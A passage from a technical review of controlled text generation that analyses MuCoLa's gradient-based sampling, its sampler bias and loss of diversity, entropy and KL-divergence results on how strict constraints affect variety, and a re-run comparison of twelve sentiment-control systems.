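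| MuCoLa, one classifier | Yelp | 83.0% / 83.6% / 83.0% | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 76.0% | 32.2 |
| MuCoLa, two classifiers | both | 93.7% / 91.0% / 96.0% | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 76.7% | 28.9 |
| MuCoLa, GeDi-type model | SST-2 | 86.3% / 80.3% / 93.3% | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 77.7% | 45.6 |
| MuCoLa, DExperts-type models | SST-2 | 89.3% / 83.7% / 93.7% | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 79.7% | 32.2 |
| MuCoLa, label in words | none | 87.3% / 91.0% / 93.0% | 0.54 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 77.2% | 53.0 |

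GeDi has the strongest control but produces the worst text. DExperts and MuCoLa with two classifiers come next in control, and they are nearly tied on two of the external classifiers. MuCoLa leads by 7.6 points on the third, but this lead means less because that classifier and one of the two that steered MuCoLa were both trained on Yelp reviews.

Every version of MuCoLa comes closer to GPT-2's perplexity than any other system does, but most fall below it, and the Dist scores suggest that the text has become less varied. The 20 continuations of a prompt contain about 256 different tokens without steering and about 200 with the SST-2 classifier. The number of repeated three-token sequences rises from about 8 to about 32. Using two classifiers together lowered Dist-3 further. Kumar and colleagues mention a "slight decline" in diversity and consider it an acceptable trade-off for control.

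The rows with borrowed steering models come closest to isolating the effect of the sampling procedure. Moving from GeDi to MuCoLa with a GeDi-type model cuts perplexity from 268.7 to 45.6 and raises grammaticality by 24 points, but lowers control by 6 to 16 points. Moving from DExperts to MuCoLa with DExperts-type models cuts perplexity from 55.4 to 32.2 and keeps control within 2 points. Dist-1 drops steeply in both cases, from 0.69 to 0.50 and from 0.61 to 0.51. Since the type of steering model and its training data are the same in each pair, the loss of vocabulary probably comes from MuCoLa's sampling procedure.

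### What annotators preferred

In a separate test, annotators compared single continuations from MuCoLa and DExperts. The remaining judgments in each row were ties:

| Task and question | MuCoLa better | DExperts better |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity: less toxic | 8.5% | 9.5% |
| Toxicity: more on topic | 22.5% | 19.0% |
| Toxicity: more fluent | 22.5% | 23.0% |
| Sentiment: more positive | 23.3% | 16.7% |
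| Sentiment: more on topic | 26.7% | 13.3% |
| Sentiment: more fluent | 7.8% | 10.0% |

The two systems were about equally good. MuCoLa's clearest advantage was staying on topic, which fits a method that departs from the base model's probabilities only where it must. But the sentiment test collected only 90 judgments (15 prompts, two continuations each, three annotators per pair), and MuCoLa's lead in topicality was 24 votes to 12.

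These ratings don't measure diversity, because an annotator who sees only one continuation from each system can't tell whether the other 19 use the same words.

Kumar and colleagues also found that lower perplexity did not always mean higher fluency ratings. They used MuCoLa to generate sentences containing four or five given words, such as "dog", "leash", "sidewalk" and "walk". Its output had lower perplexity than that of NeuroLogic, a system built for such tasks (23.50 against 28.61), but annotators rated it less fluent (2.29 out of 3 against 2.53).

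### Repetition at 50 tokens

Longer passages often ended in repetition. With the SST-2 classifier, one continuation of "Once upon a time" says the writer was a big fan of *The Big Lebowski* and that the film was a big part of the writer's life, then starts again with "I was a big fan of the". Another, with the Yelp classifier, lists people who were "the most beautiful", "the most kind" and "the most just".

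The scores show the same decline. At 50 tokens, the SST-2 version had a perplexity of 15.3 and a Dist-3 of 0.76, compared with 36.3 and 0.94 for unsteered GPT-2. Twenty passages of that length contain 960 three-token sequences, of which about 200 were repeats in the SST-2 version and about 20 in the unsteered text. DExperts had the same Dist-3 as unsteered GPT-2.

Kumar and colleagues say this is expected, because language models assign high probabilities to repetitive text and MuCoLa searches for high-probability passages. They suggest adding another limit that penalizes repetition.

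### Fifteen to twenty times slower

MuCoLa makes up to 250 updates, each requiring a forward pass through the language model and the classifier and a backward pass to compute gradients. It takes 15 to 20 times as long as generating text from left to right. It uses less memory than earlier gradient methods, which stored a number for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary at every position. With one classifier on a 24-gigabyte graphics card, MuCoLa could handle 500 tokens, compared with 20 for those methods.

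For the tasks in the tables above, it would take less computation to generate ordinary samples until one falls within the limit. The external classifiers judged about half of GPT-2's unsteered continuations to be positive, so at a lenient threshold this would take two attempts on average. MuCoLa takes as long as generating 15 to 20 ordinary samples. Discarding samples would therefore be faster whenever more than about one in 15 passes, but it was not among the baselines. MuCoLa's search makes more sense where acceptable passages are very rare. For example, hardly any random sentence contains four prescribed words, but 99.7% of MuCoLa's sentences did.

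### Does a satisfied limit leave a true sample?

If samples that violate the threshold are discarded, the rest follow the base model's distribution exactly, restricted to passages that meet the threshold. Kumar and colleagues make the same claim for MuCoLa. Once every multiplier has fallen to zero, the energy is just $-\log P(y \mid x)$, and they conclude that low-energy passages are "true samples from the LM distribution".

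The premise is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because a likely passage can differ from a typical sample. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of ten flips is all heads. That sequence has a probability of only 0.6%, and a typical sample contains about six heads. A search for low energy would tend toward the sequence of ten heads.

Two details of the algorithm favor likely passages in this way. First, the published pseudocode returns the most probable passage that met the limits during the run. Second, the noise ends at a low level. In standard theory, with small steps and no projection, Langevin dynamics settles into a distribution proportional to $P^{1/\beta}$ once the multipliers are zero. This equals $P$ only at β = 1. MuCoLa finishes at β = 0.05, an exponent of 20, so a passage twice as probable as another under $P$ becomes about a million times as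 likely to be sampled. In practice, the search gets stuck long before it finds the most probable passage, which presumably protects the shorter texts from the worst repetition.

The measurements also suggest that MuCoLa's outputs are not true samples. True samples would repeat themselves about as rarely as ordinary ones. In Holtzman and colleagues' experiment, loops were rare in sampled text and common only when the program always took the most likely token. The threshold can't explain much of the lost diversity either. If half of all unsteered texts satisfy it, excluding the other half at most doubles the probability of any remaining text. Positive text may have a narrower vocabulary, but DExperts produced mostly positive text with a Dist-1 of 0.61.

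Even MuCoLa's good perplexity on the toxicity task is doubtful evidence. GPT-2's 25.45 comes from nucleus sampling, while MuCoLa's stated target is the full distribution. Holtzman and colleagues found that text sampled from the full distribution had a perplexity about 1.7 times that of text from nucleus sampling with $p = 0.95$. By that ratio, samples from the full distribution would have a perplexity above 40 here, so MuCoLa's 29.92 would be too low.

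### Why the projection biases the sampler

*Structured Voronoi Sampling* (Amini, Du and Cotterell, 2023) points out a deeper problem with the projection, which changing the noise and the selection rule would not fix. MuCoLa is a Markov chain Monte Carlo method, which means it makes a long series of random changes so that, in the long run, each passage turns up as often as its probability requires. That guarantee depends on a precise balance between the chance of every move and the chance of the reverse move, and snapping each vector to the nearest token upsets this balance.

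Du, Amini and colleagues (2024), in *Principled Gradient-Based MCMC for Conditional Sampling of Text*, explain why the distribution MuCoLa samples from must be wrong. The update uses only the slope of the energy at each real token, not the energy itself. Suppose there are only two tokens, at −1 and +1 on a line, and the slope is zero at both. Noise is then equally likely to move MuCoLa from either token to the other, so MuCoLa produces each half the time, even if the first should be ten times as likely. Many energy functions have the same slopes at the tokens, and MuCoLa can sample correctly for at most one of them.

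Crowding among the embeddings also distorts the sampling. In an example from the same paper, "water" and "beer" are equally likely, but "beer" has close neighbors such as "booze" and "hooch". A noisy step toward "beer" often lands closer to one of these neighbors, so the projection selects "beer" too rarely.

To measure the error exactly, Du and colleagues built a miniature language model whose texts are five tokens long, each either −1 or +1. The energy is

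$$U(x) = -b \sum_{i=1}^{5} x_i x_{i+1}$$

with the fifth token counted as a neighbor of the first and $b$ a positive constant. Neighbors that agree lower the energy, so the two uniform texts are the most likely. There are only 32 possible texts, few enough to calculate both the correct distribution and the one that MuCoLa approaches after infinitely many steps. The two did not coincide at any step size. Over part of the range they were fairly close, however, and the researchers suggest that this may be why MuCoLa outperforms an earlier gradient-based sampler, COLD, whose distribution was far off. The example proves that MuCoLa is biased, but the size of the bias in a real language model is a separate question.

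Amini and colleagues examined that question by using MuCoLa to sample from a GPT-2 fine-tuned on restaurant reviews, without any steering. MuCoLa's texts had perplexities broadly similar to those of ordinary samples, but it produced the most typical texts too often and unusual ones too rarely. Because no classifier was involved, only the sampler could have caused this.

### Better samplers, still with little variety

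Structured Voronoi Sampling (SVS) assigns each token the region of space closer to it than to any other token, and spreads the token's probability over that region. The sampler moves through this space like a particle with momentum. When it reaches the border of a less likely token's region, it crosses and slows down if it has enough energy, and otherwise bounces back. A final test accepts or rejects the move based on the change in total energy.

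Amini and colleagues compared SVS with other systems on 120 sentences per task. These are the results for positive sentiment, including a simpler Langevin sampler that uses the same regions:

| System | Judged positive | Perplexity | Dist-1 | Dist-2 | Dist-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, unsteered | 55% | 21.3 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| FUDGE | 57% | 24.3 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| MuCoLa | 66% | 85.7 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
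| Langevin with regions | 82% | 26.8 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| SVS | 84% | 32.7 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.41 |

SVS has much better control than MuCoLa and far lower perplexity. The results were similar on a second task, writing restaurant reviews for a given type of food. There, 92% of SVS's reviews were on target, compared with 58% of MuCoLa's, and perplexity was 13.9 for SVS and 33.1 for MuCoLa.

The version of MuCoLa in this experiment adds the classifier's score to the energy with a fixed weight of 2, whereas the original uses a threshold and a multiplier that can fall to zero. This difference may be one reason MuCoLa's perplexity is so much worse here than in Kumar and colleagues' own tests. The comparison is therefore better evidence about the samplers than about thresholds.

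Amini and colleagues describe the texts from SVS as comparably diverse, which is hard to reconcile with a Dist-1 of 0.14, half of MuCoLa's score and about a third of the unsteered model's. Correct sampling should not reduce diversity this much. More than half of the unsteered texts are already positive, so if the classifier confidently labels them as positive, no text can be more than about twice as likely under the steered distribution as it was before. The low score suggests that SVS does not reach its target distribution either.

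A known reason why it might not is that SVS treats all tokens' regions as equal in size. An exact version would have to calculate each region's size in a space with hundreds of dimensions, which is infeasible. The regions are equal in the five-token example, where SVS is exact, but not in GPT-2. SVS is also slow, taking 84 seconds per batch compared with 30 for MuCoLa and 10 for FUDGE.

Du and colleagues' sampler proposes real tokens directly, which avoids both the projection and the regions. It favors nearby tokens in the direction of lower energy. It can compute the probability of each move and of its reverse, so a standard accept-or-reject test can remove the bias. In their experiments, the corrected samplers wrote more fluent text than earlier gradient-based methods and followed the control target better. *Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation* (2023),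 an earlier version of the paper, had already concluded that all previous attempts of this kind sample incorrectly.

A correct sampler does not necessarily produce better text, though. Du and colleagues note that a biased method may get near its target faster, or that the bias may compensate for flaws in the energy function. One such flaw in GPT-2 is that its full distribution includes the implausible tokens that nucleus sampling was invented to remove, and a correct sampler would reproduce them.

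## Why stricter thresholds tend to reduce diversity

MuCoLa's outputs repeat one another more than unsteered text does, and its biased sampler may not be the only cause. The strictness of the constraints may also contribute, as Kumar and colleagues write that "making a constraint stricter leads to a decline in diversity". Their measurements support this only weakly, but probability theory gives a better reason to expect it and also predicts exceptions.

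### Four toxicity limits on 100 prompts

Kumar and colleagues repeated the detoxification experiment on 100 random prompts with four values of the limit ε:

| Limit ε | Toxicity probability | Average maximum toxicity | Dist-1 | Dist-2 | Dist-3 | CoLA score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.268 | 0.351 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 87.5% | 32.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.200 | 0.352 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 87.5% | 33.0 |
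| 0.1 | 0.158 | 0.320 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 86.3% | 31.2 |
| 0.01 | 0.094 | 0.302 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 87.1% | 28.8 |

Tightening the limit from 0.5 to 0.01 cuts the toxicity probability by about two thirds but lowers Dist-1 by only 0.03. For 25 continuations of 20 tokens, that is a drop from about 290 distinct tokens to about 275. The two loosest limits do not measurably reduce diversity, since their Dist scores equal those of unsteered GPT-2 on the full set of 10,000 prompts.

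The table has no error bars, but two extra runs at the strictest limit give a rough idea of the noise. MuCoLa normally starts from random tokens. When the researchers started it from zeros or from greedily decoded text instead, the Dist scores changed by at most 0.01, while perplexity ranged from 28.6 to 35.3. The drop in Dist-1 is therefore probably real, but the drop in perplexity from 32.1 to 28.8 could easily be chance. (The toxicity probabilities can't be shares of exactly 100 prompts, because they would then be whole hundredths. A few prompts presumably dropped out of most runs.)

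*Constrained Discrete Diffusion* (2025) describes a later system that also enforces toxicity limits. The paper tests several limits on toxic prompts, and the outputs meet every one. But it compares systems on perplexity, coherence and violations of the limit, which don't show whether the outputs became less diverse.

### One sentiment classifier or two

Kumar and colleagues cite their sentiment experiments, not this sweep, for the claim about diversity. But the published sentiment results don't compare different thresholds. The closest comparison is between steering with the SST-2 classifier alone and steering with the SST-2 and Yelp classifiers together, which is stricter because a text has to satisfy both.

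| Length in tokens | Steering classifiers | Dist-1 | Dist-2 | Dist-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | one | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| 12 | two | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| 20 | one | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| 20 | two | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| 50 | one | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| 50 | two | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

Diversity falls at 12 tokens and rises at 50. At 20 tokens, outputs with two classifiers contain slightly more distinct words but about twice as many repeated three-token sequences.

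The 50-token result may not be reliable. The row for two classifiers lists 94.0%, 91.3% and 94.7% positive and a perplexity of 29.4, and the 12-token row lists the same four numbers, which looks like a copying error. The Dist and CoLA scores differ between the two rows, so they may be correct, but this can't be confirmed from the table alone.

Adding the Yelp classifier also changes the kind of text that passes, because it learned from reviews of businesses rather than films. The results are somewhat more consistent when the Yelp classifier is the starting point. Adding the SST-2 classifier to it lowers Dist-3 at all three lengths (from 0.75 to 0.71, from 0.80 to 0.74 and from 0.85 to 0.79), though Dist-1 still rises at 20 and 50 tokens. The experiments therefore suggest that a stricter requirement leads to more repeated phrases, but they provide little evidence about its effect on vocabulary.

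### Fewer passing texts, fewer different outputs

Suppose a prompt has eight possible continuations, all equally likely. Six pass a loose threshold, three pass a tighter one, and only one passes the tightest. An ideal sampler would discard the continuations that fail and leave the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged.

Entropy measures how much variety is left. For a distribution $q$ over texts it is

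$$H(q) = -\sum_y q(y)\,\log_2 q(y)$$

in bits. With $n$ equally likely texts this equals $\log_2 n$, so each extra bit doubles the number of options. The expected number of different texts among 25 draws is $n\,\big(1 - (1 - 1/n)^{25}\big)$, because each draw misses a given text with probability $1 - 1/n$.

| Texts that pass | Entropy | Different texts expected in 25 draws | Divergence from the base model |
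|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.00 bits | 7.7 | 0 bits |
| 6 | 2.58 bits | 5.9 | 0.42 bits |
| 3 | 1.58 bits | 3.0 | 1.42 bits |
| 1 | 0 bits | 1.0 | 3.00 bits |

Entropy is calculated over whole texts and Dist-n over short word sequences, but they often rise and fall together. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports a rank correlation of 0.89 between entropy and n-gram diversity during training. Both tend to decline during training, so some correlation is expected.

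Diversity of content and diversity of wording can move in opposite directions. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) constructs a case in which a model settles on fewer problem-solving strategies while its word choice becomes less predictable. The entropy over strategies falls from 2.77 to 2.14, and the entropy over tokens rises from 6.85 to 7.27. Similarly, steered stories could all follow one plot and still have high Dist scores.

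### The smallest possible departure from the base model

The last column of the table is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. For texts that have to pass a limit, it has a simple form. Let $S$ be the set of texts that pass and $Z$ their total probability under the base model $P$. Discarding everything else leaves $Q(y) = P(y)/Z$ for the texts in $S$, so

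$$D(Q \,\|\, P) = \sum_{y \in S} Q(y)\,\log_2\frac{Q(y)}{P(y)} = \sum_{y \in S} Q(y)\,\log_2\frac{1}{Z} = -\log_2 Z$$

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, uses the fact that no other distribution can satisfy the limit every time and stay closer to the base model. For any distribution $R$ that contains only passing texts,

$$D(R \,\|\, P) = D(R \,\|\, Q) - \log_2 Z,$$

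and $D(R \,\|\, Q)$ is never negative. Tightening a limit can only remove texts from $S$, so $Z$ can't rise and the smallest possible divergence can't fall.

The divergence from the unsteered model depends heavily on the task. If half of the unsteered texts are positive, requiring all of them to be positive produces a divergence of 1 bit. After a bleak opening where only 2% are positive, the divergence is 5.6 bits. Removing toxic text after harmless prompts should cause almost no divergence. If 97% of continuations pass, it is 0.04 bits. The steering classifier probably also rejects some harmless text when the limit is 0.01, but Kumar and colleagues don't report what share of unsteered texts would pass.

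Accepting a few failures makes control cheaper. If a share $Z$ of unsteered texts passes, the smallest divergence at which a share $\mu$ can pass is

$$\mu \log_2\frac{\mu}{Z} + (1-\mu)\log_2\frac{1-\mu}{1-Z}$$

Starting from 50%, reaching 90% costs 0.53 bits and reaching 99% costs 0.92.

### When a stricter limit increases diversity

Tightening a limit can raise entropy, even though it can't reduce divergence from the base model. Suppose one continuation has a probability of 60% and four others have 10% each, which gives an entropy of 1.77 bits. If the limit excludes the dominant continuation, the other four have 25% each, and the entropy rises to 2 bits. This could happen after an opening that GPT-2 nearly always completes with the same insult.

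To see when entropy rises, split the base model's entropy into the uncertainty about whether a text passes and the uncertainty about which text it is:

$$H(P) = h(Z) + Z\,H_{\text{pass}} + (1-Z)\,H_{\text{fail}}$$

Here $h(Z) = -Z\log_2 Z - (1-Z)\log_2(1-Z)$, and $H_{\text{pass}}$ and $H_{\text{fail}}$ are the entropies within the passing and failing texts. Rearranging gives the change that the limit causes:

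$$H_{\text{pass}} - H(P) = (1-Z)\,(H_{\text{pass}} - H_{\text{fail}}) - h(Z)$$

Entropy rises if the passing texts are sufficiently more varied than the failing ones. In the example, the four passing texts have an entropy of 2 bits and the single failing text has none, so entropy rises by 0.6 × 2 − 0.97 = 0.23 bits.

If passing and failing texts are equally varied, entropy falls by $h(Z)$, which is at most 1 bit. Weng and colleagues measured an entropy of 52.06 for GPT-2 Large's continuations of toxicity prompts. They don't give the unit, but if it is nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), this is about 75 bits, so losing 1 bit would hardly matter. Variety would fall a lot only if the passing texts were much more alike than the failing ones.

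Whether the limit reduces diversity can also depend on how many texts someone samples. In the example with the dominant continuation, the limit raises the average number of different texts in 5 draws from 2.6 to 3.1. With 25 draws, it lowers the average from 4.7 to 4.0, because even the rarer texts have usually appeared by then and the limit has removed one of the five possible texts. Real prompts resemble the case with few draws, since a language model has far more than 25 possible continuations.

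Stricter thresholds tend to reduce diversity, though not every increase in strictness does. But if the threshold keeps getting stricter until only one text is left, entropy falls to zero.

### Turning up the strength smoothly

GeDi and DExperts have a control strength instead of a threshold. An idealized version of such a system would reweight whole texts by a score $r(y)$ for the attribute:

$$P_\alpha(y) = \frac{P(y)\,e^{\alpha r(y)}}{Z_\alpha}, \qquad Z_\alpha = \sum_y P(y)\,e^{\alpha r(y)}$$

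A small increase in α shifts probability toward texts with above-average scores. The average of any other property $g$ of the texts therefore rises if $g$ tends to be high where $r$ is high. Differentiating gives the exact rate, in which every average, variance and covariance is taken under $P_\alpha$:

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\,E[g] = \text{Cov}(g, r)$$

With $g = r$, the covariance is the variance of $r$, so the average score rises at the rate

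$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\,E[r] = \text{Var}(r)$$

Stronger steering always increases control unless all the remaining texts have the same score.

For entropy, start from $\log P_\alpha(y) = \log P(y) + \alpha r(y) - \log Z_\alpha$, with natural logarithms. Averaging and changing the sign gives

$$H(P_\alpha) = \log Z_\alpha - \alpha E[r] - E[\log P]$$

The derivative of $\log Z_\alpha$ is $E[r]$, which cancels against part of the derivative of $\alpha E[r]$. What remains is

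$$\frac{dH}{d\alpha} = -\text{Cov}(\log P, r) - \alpha\,\text{Var}(r)$$

The second term can only lower entropy, and it is zero when steering begins. Its size equals the rate at which the divergence from the base model grows. The first term lowers entropy if the base model already favors high-scoring texts, and raises it if high-scoring texts are unlikely under that model.

Liu derives the same formula for reinforcement learning, with α corresponding to training time, and concludes that entropy rises at first only if successful strategies start out too rare. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) similarly explains that rewarding responses that are already likely makes a model's output more predictable, while rewarding unlikely ones flattens the distribution.

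The five continuations from the previous example illustrate both cases. In the table below, wanted texts have a score of 1 and unwanted ones a score of 0:

| α | Four rare texts wanted: share of output | Entropy | Common text wanted: share of output | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 1.77 bits | 60% | 1.77 bits |
| 1 | 64% | 2.23 bits | 80% | 1.11 bits |
| 1.79 | 80% | 2.32 bits | 90% | 0.67 bits |
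| 3 | 93% | 2.23 bits | 97% | 0.27 bits |
| 6 | 99.6% | 2.03 bits | 99.8% | 0.02 bits |

When the rare texts are wanted, entropy rises until α = 1.79, where all five texts are equally likely, and then falls to 2 bits. If the common text is wanted instead, entropy falls from the start.

*Selective Expert Guidance for Effective and Diverse Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves a related result about the highest possible entropy at a given success rate. If $K$ of $N$ possible texts are wanted, this maximum falls once the wanted texts make up more than $K/N$ of the output. With four wanted texts out of five, it starts to fall at 80%, which is where the entropy in the table peaks. A real language model gives most possible strings of words almost no probability, so its entropy starts far below the maximum and could rise even while the maximum falls.

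### Why choosing one token at a time gives a different result

These formulas reweight finished texts. To sample from the same distribution one token at a time, a program would have to multiply each token's base probability by the average of $e^{\alpha r}$ over every ending the token could lead to. In general, token-by-token decoding is exact when the score of an unfinished text equals the expected score of the finished one (*Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, 2025). FUDGE, GeDi and DExperts only approximate that expectation.

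*Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) gives a small example of how enforcing a rule one digit at a time can distort probabilities. A model writes three digits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the text must contain exactly one 1. Three of the eight possible strings pass (001, 010 and 100), so each should have a probability of 1/3. A program that only blocks digits that would break the rule still chooses 0 or 1 with equal probability for the first digit. If it picks 1, the rest must be 00, so 100 gets a probability of 1/2 and the other two strings get 1/4 each. This distribution has an entropy of 1.5 bits, compared with 1.58 bits if all three strings were equally likely.

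Such errors can also make text more varied. Suppose a text starts with A or B with equal probability, and only one ending of each passes the threshold. That ending has a probability of 10% after A and 100% after B. Exact sampling from the two passing texts would choose the one that starts with A 1 time in 11, for an entropy of 0.44 bits. A program that ignores the endings when it chooses the first token would choose each passing text half the time, for an entropy of 1 bit.

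Large exponents cause a further error. For example, if "okay" always leads to texts with a 0.5 probability of being positive, and "not" leads equally often to texts at 0.9 and at 0.1, the average is 0.5 for both words. Raising these averages to the 30th power therefore gives the words equal weight. Raising the probabilities of the finished texts to the 30th power and then averaging would favor "not" by a factor of about 23 million, because its better endings score much higher.

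The formulas for α hold for a single next-token choice, where $r$ is the token's score. But stronger steering also changes the preceding words, so the formulas don't predict the entropy of the finished text. They are consistent with the sweeps by Gu and colleagues, where average Dist-3 barely changed for GeDi, FUDGE and DExperts, but they don't explain that result.

Weng and colleagues' system, TRACE, comes closer to the exact calculation. They trained a hidden Markov model, which moves through hidden states and produces a token from each, to imitate GPT-2 Large. They combined it with a classifier that gives every token a fixed weight between 0 and 1 and multiplies the weights together. Both are simple enough that the program can sum over all possible endings exactly, working backward from the last token, though the sum is exact only for the hidden Markov model. TRACE then multiplies GPT-2's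 next-token probabilities by the result.

Weng and colleagues compared TRACE with DPO, or direct preference optimization, which retrains the model to prefer some texts over others:

| System | Toxicity probability | Entropy | Dist-2 | Dist-3 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unsteered | 0.254 | 52.06 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 25.57 |
| TRACE | 0.026 | 52.54 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 27.51 |
| DPO | 0.026 | 39.52 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 21.59 |

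Both systems lower the toxicity probability by the same amount, but DPO also reduces entropy by about a quarter, while TRACE does not. The unsteered score is about half the usual 0.520, perhaps because Perspective API had changed, so these figures aren't comparable with MuCoLa's. With Gemma-2B, a newer base model, TRACE again left Dist-2 at 0.86, while DPO lowered it to 0.74. The small divergence calculated for detoxification would suggest that diversity can be preserved, because removing a few percent of the texts does not require the rest to become more alike.

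### What else could make the outputs repetitive

If a toxicity limit reduces diversity so little in principle, most of the diversity MuCoLa loses may have other causes. One is its tendency to settle on likely passages, which means it can meet the limit and still produce only a few of the texts that pass.

Dymetman uses a toy model of reinforcement learning to show how much this can matter. The base model writes three tokens from a vocabulary of three, and a text passes if its first and last tokens match. About 35% of the base model's texts pass, and keeping only those lowers entropy from about 3.1 to 2.0 nats. Dymetman then trained a model that has access only to the previous token, so it can't use the first token directly when it generates the third. When training strongly favored passing texts, the model's entropy fell to 0.04 nats, and it wrote "0, 0, 0" 99.6% of the time. The matching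 requirement accounts for only about a third of the lost entropy. MuCoLa involves no such training, but the example shows that near-perfect control can come with a larger loss of diversity than the constraint makes necessary.

A preference for likely text can't explain every case, however. In *Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation*, MuCoLa's restaurant reviews had low diversity together with high perplexity. The table compares them with reviews from two of the corrected samplers, one of them a hybrid that switches to changing one word at a time as the text takes shape:

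| System | On target | Perplexity | Dist-1 | Dist-2 | Dist-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, unsteered | 12% | 5.1 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| MuCoLa | 58% | 33.1 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Corrected sampler | 96% | 6.8 | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| Corrected hybrid | 99% | 5.2 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.68 |

The corrected samplers follow the target far more reliably than MuCoLa and use more varied phrases, though fewer different words. Their Dist-3 matches or exceeds that of unsteered text. Each row covers only 140 sentences, and MuCoLa again used a fixed weight instead of a threshold. Still, better control did not come with more repeated phrases in this comparison, so at least some of MuCoLa's repetition seems to come from its sampler.

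Stock phrases are another likely cause, especially for sentiment. A steering classifier trained on reviews responds to words like "great" and "beautiful", and its gradient pulls every passage toward them. After "Once upon a time", the SST-2 version of MuCoLa describes a world that was "a very beautiful, and a very good, place". The Yelp version writes "I had a great time" and continues with "a very nice and very good-looking man". A strict threshold may also reject a cheerful story that uses none of these words, if the classifier isn't confident enough that it is positive.

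Detoxification doesn't require particular phrases, because most ordinary text is harmless. This is consistent with the smaller loss of diversity on the toxicity task, where Dist-1 fell by 0.03, compared with 0.14 when a single SST-2 classifier steered 20-token texts toward positive sentiment.

The sweep could also understate the effect of strict limits, because MuCoLa uses an unsteered sample when its search keeps failing. These samples are probably more common under strict limits, and they would add varied text that may not meet the limit.

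To help separate these causes, researchers could generate many unsteered continuations per prompt, keep 25 that meet each limit, and compute Dist-n on those. Any decline would come from the limit and the classifier that enforces it, and any further decline in MuCoLa's outputs would come from its sampler.

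## Twelve systems re-run under one set of tests

Most of the scores so far come from researchers who were presenting their own system and chose the prompts, the classifiers and their rivals' settings. Michela Lorandi and Anya Belz, who wrote *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, re-ran twelve systems that other people had built, using the same prompts and scoring for all. Many of their results differ from the published ones, and at least one difference probably comes from a mistake in the re-run.

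### Choosing and testing the systems

In September 2023 Lorandi and Belz searched the ACL Anthology, the main online archive of research on language processing, and found 380 papers. Of these, 110 presented a new control method and 44 controlled sentiment, topic or the use of given keywords. Only 10 of the 44 came with both the public code and the trained model needed for a re-run.

They dropped two of the ten because the topics didn't match those of the other eight, and added two systems from outside the archive that most of the selected papers used as baselines. The remaining two of the twelve are general-purpose chat models, Falcon 40B Instruct and Llama 2 70B Chat, which receive the desired attribute as an ordinary instruction. The twelve include GeDi, DExperts, PPLM and CAT-PAW, but not FUDGE or MuCoLa. The tested attributes did not include toxicity.

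The prompts were 5,000 neutral sentence openings from Liu and colleagues, 1,571 items from a story-completion test, 625 captions and 35 stock openings from Dathathri and colleagues. Lorandi and Belz weighted their averages by the size of each set, so the neutral openings count for 69% of every score. For sentiment, each system generated one positive and one negative text per prompt with each of three random seeds, about 43,000 texts per system.

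The control score is the share of texts that a classifier assigns to the requested sentiment, averaged over three classifiers. DistilBERT and T5 were trained on SST-2, and DeBERTa on Yelp reviews.

| System | Average control | DistilBERT | T5 | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG | 92.63% | 92.8% | 92.8% | 92.3% |
| DisCup | 91.52% | 92.9% | 92.5% | 89.1% |
| GeDi | 91.22% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 81.0% |
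| Llama 2 70B, instruction only | 90.74% | 90.6% | 92.3% | 89.3% |
| Llama 2 70B, with two examples | 82.13% | 82.4% | 84.6% | 79.3% |
| Falcon 40B, instruction only | 79.77% | 79.8% | 79.7% | 79.9% |
| PPLM | 73.79% | 74.8% | 73.3% | 73.3% |
| Falcon 40B, with two examples | 65.79% | 66.3% | 67.2% | 63.8% |
| BOLT | 63.61% | 65.0% | 62.6% | 63.2% |
| CAT-PAW | 61.08% | 61.2% | 60.8% | 61.2% |
| DExperts | 50.41% | 50.5% | 50.3% | 50.4% |

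Prior CTG and DisCup both place learned vectors in front of the prompt, and BOLT learns adjustments to the logits while it writes.

The order of the top systems depends on DeBERTa, the third classifier. GeDi beats Prior CTG by 2 points on DistilBERT and by 5 on T5, but loses by 11 on DeBERTa. When a majority vote on each text replaces the average of the three classifiers, GeDi comes first with 97.4% and Prior CTG third with 92.4%. Lorandi and Belz preferred the average because DistilBERT and T5 agree so often that they would usually outvote DeBERTa.

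That is a fair reason, but DeBERTa also has problems. It was the least accurate of the three on a set of Yelp reviews, although it was the one trained on Yelp, and it appears to miss about 27% of positive reviews. This hurts GeDi in particular, whose negative texts were almost always recognized and whose positive texts were recognized less often. DeBERTa also comes from the team that built Prior CTG. A gap of 1 or 2 points among the leaders therefore means little, though this doesn't show that GeDi is the better system.

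### SLOR as a measure of fluency

Lorandi and Belz measured fluency mainly with SLOR, the syntactic log-odds ratio. For a text $S$ with $|S|$ tokens,

$$\text{SLOR}(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\big(\ln p_M(S) - \ln p_u(S)\big), \qquad p_u(S) = \prod_{t \in S} p(t)$$

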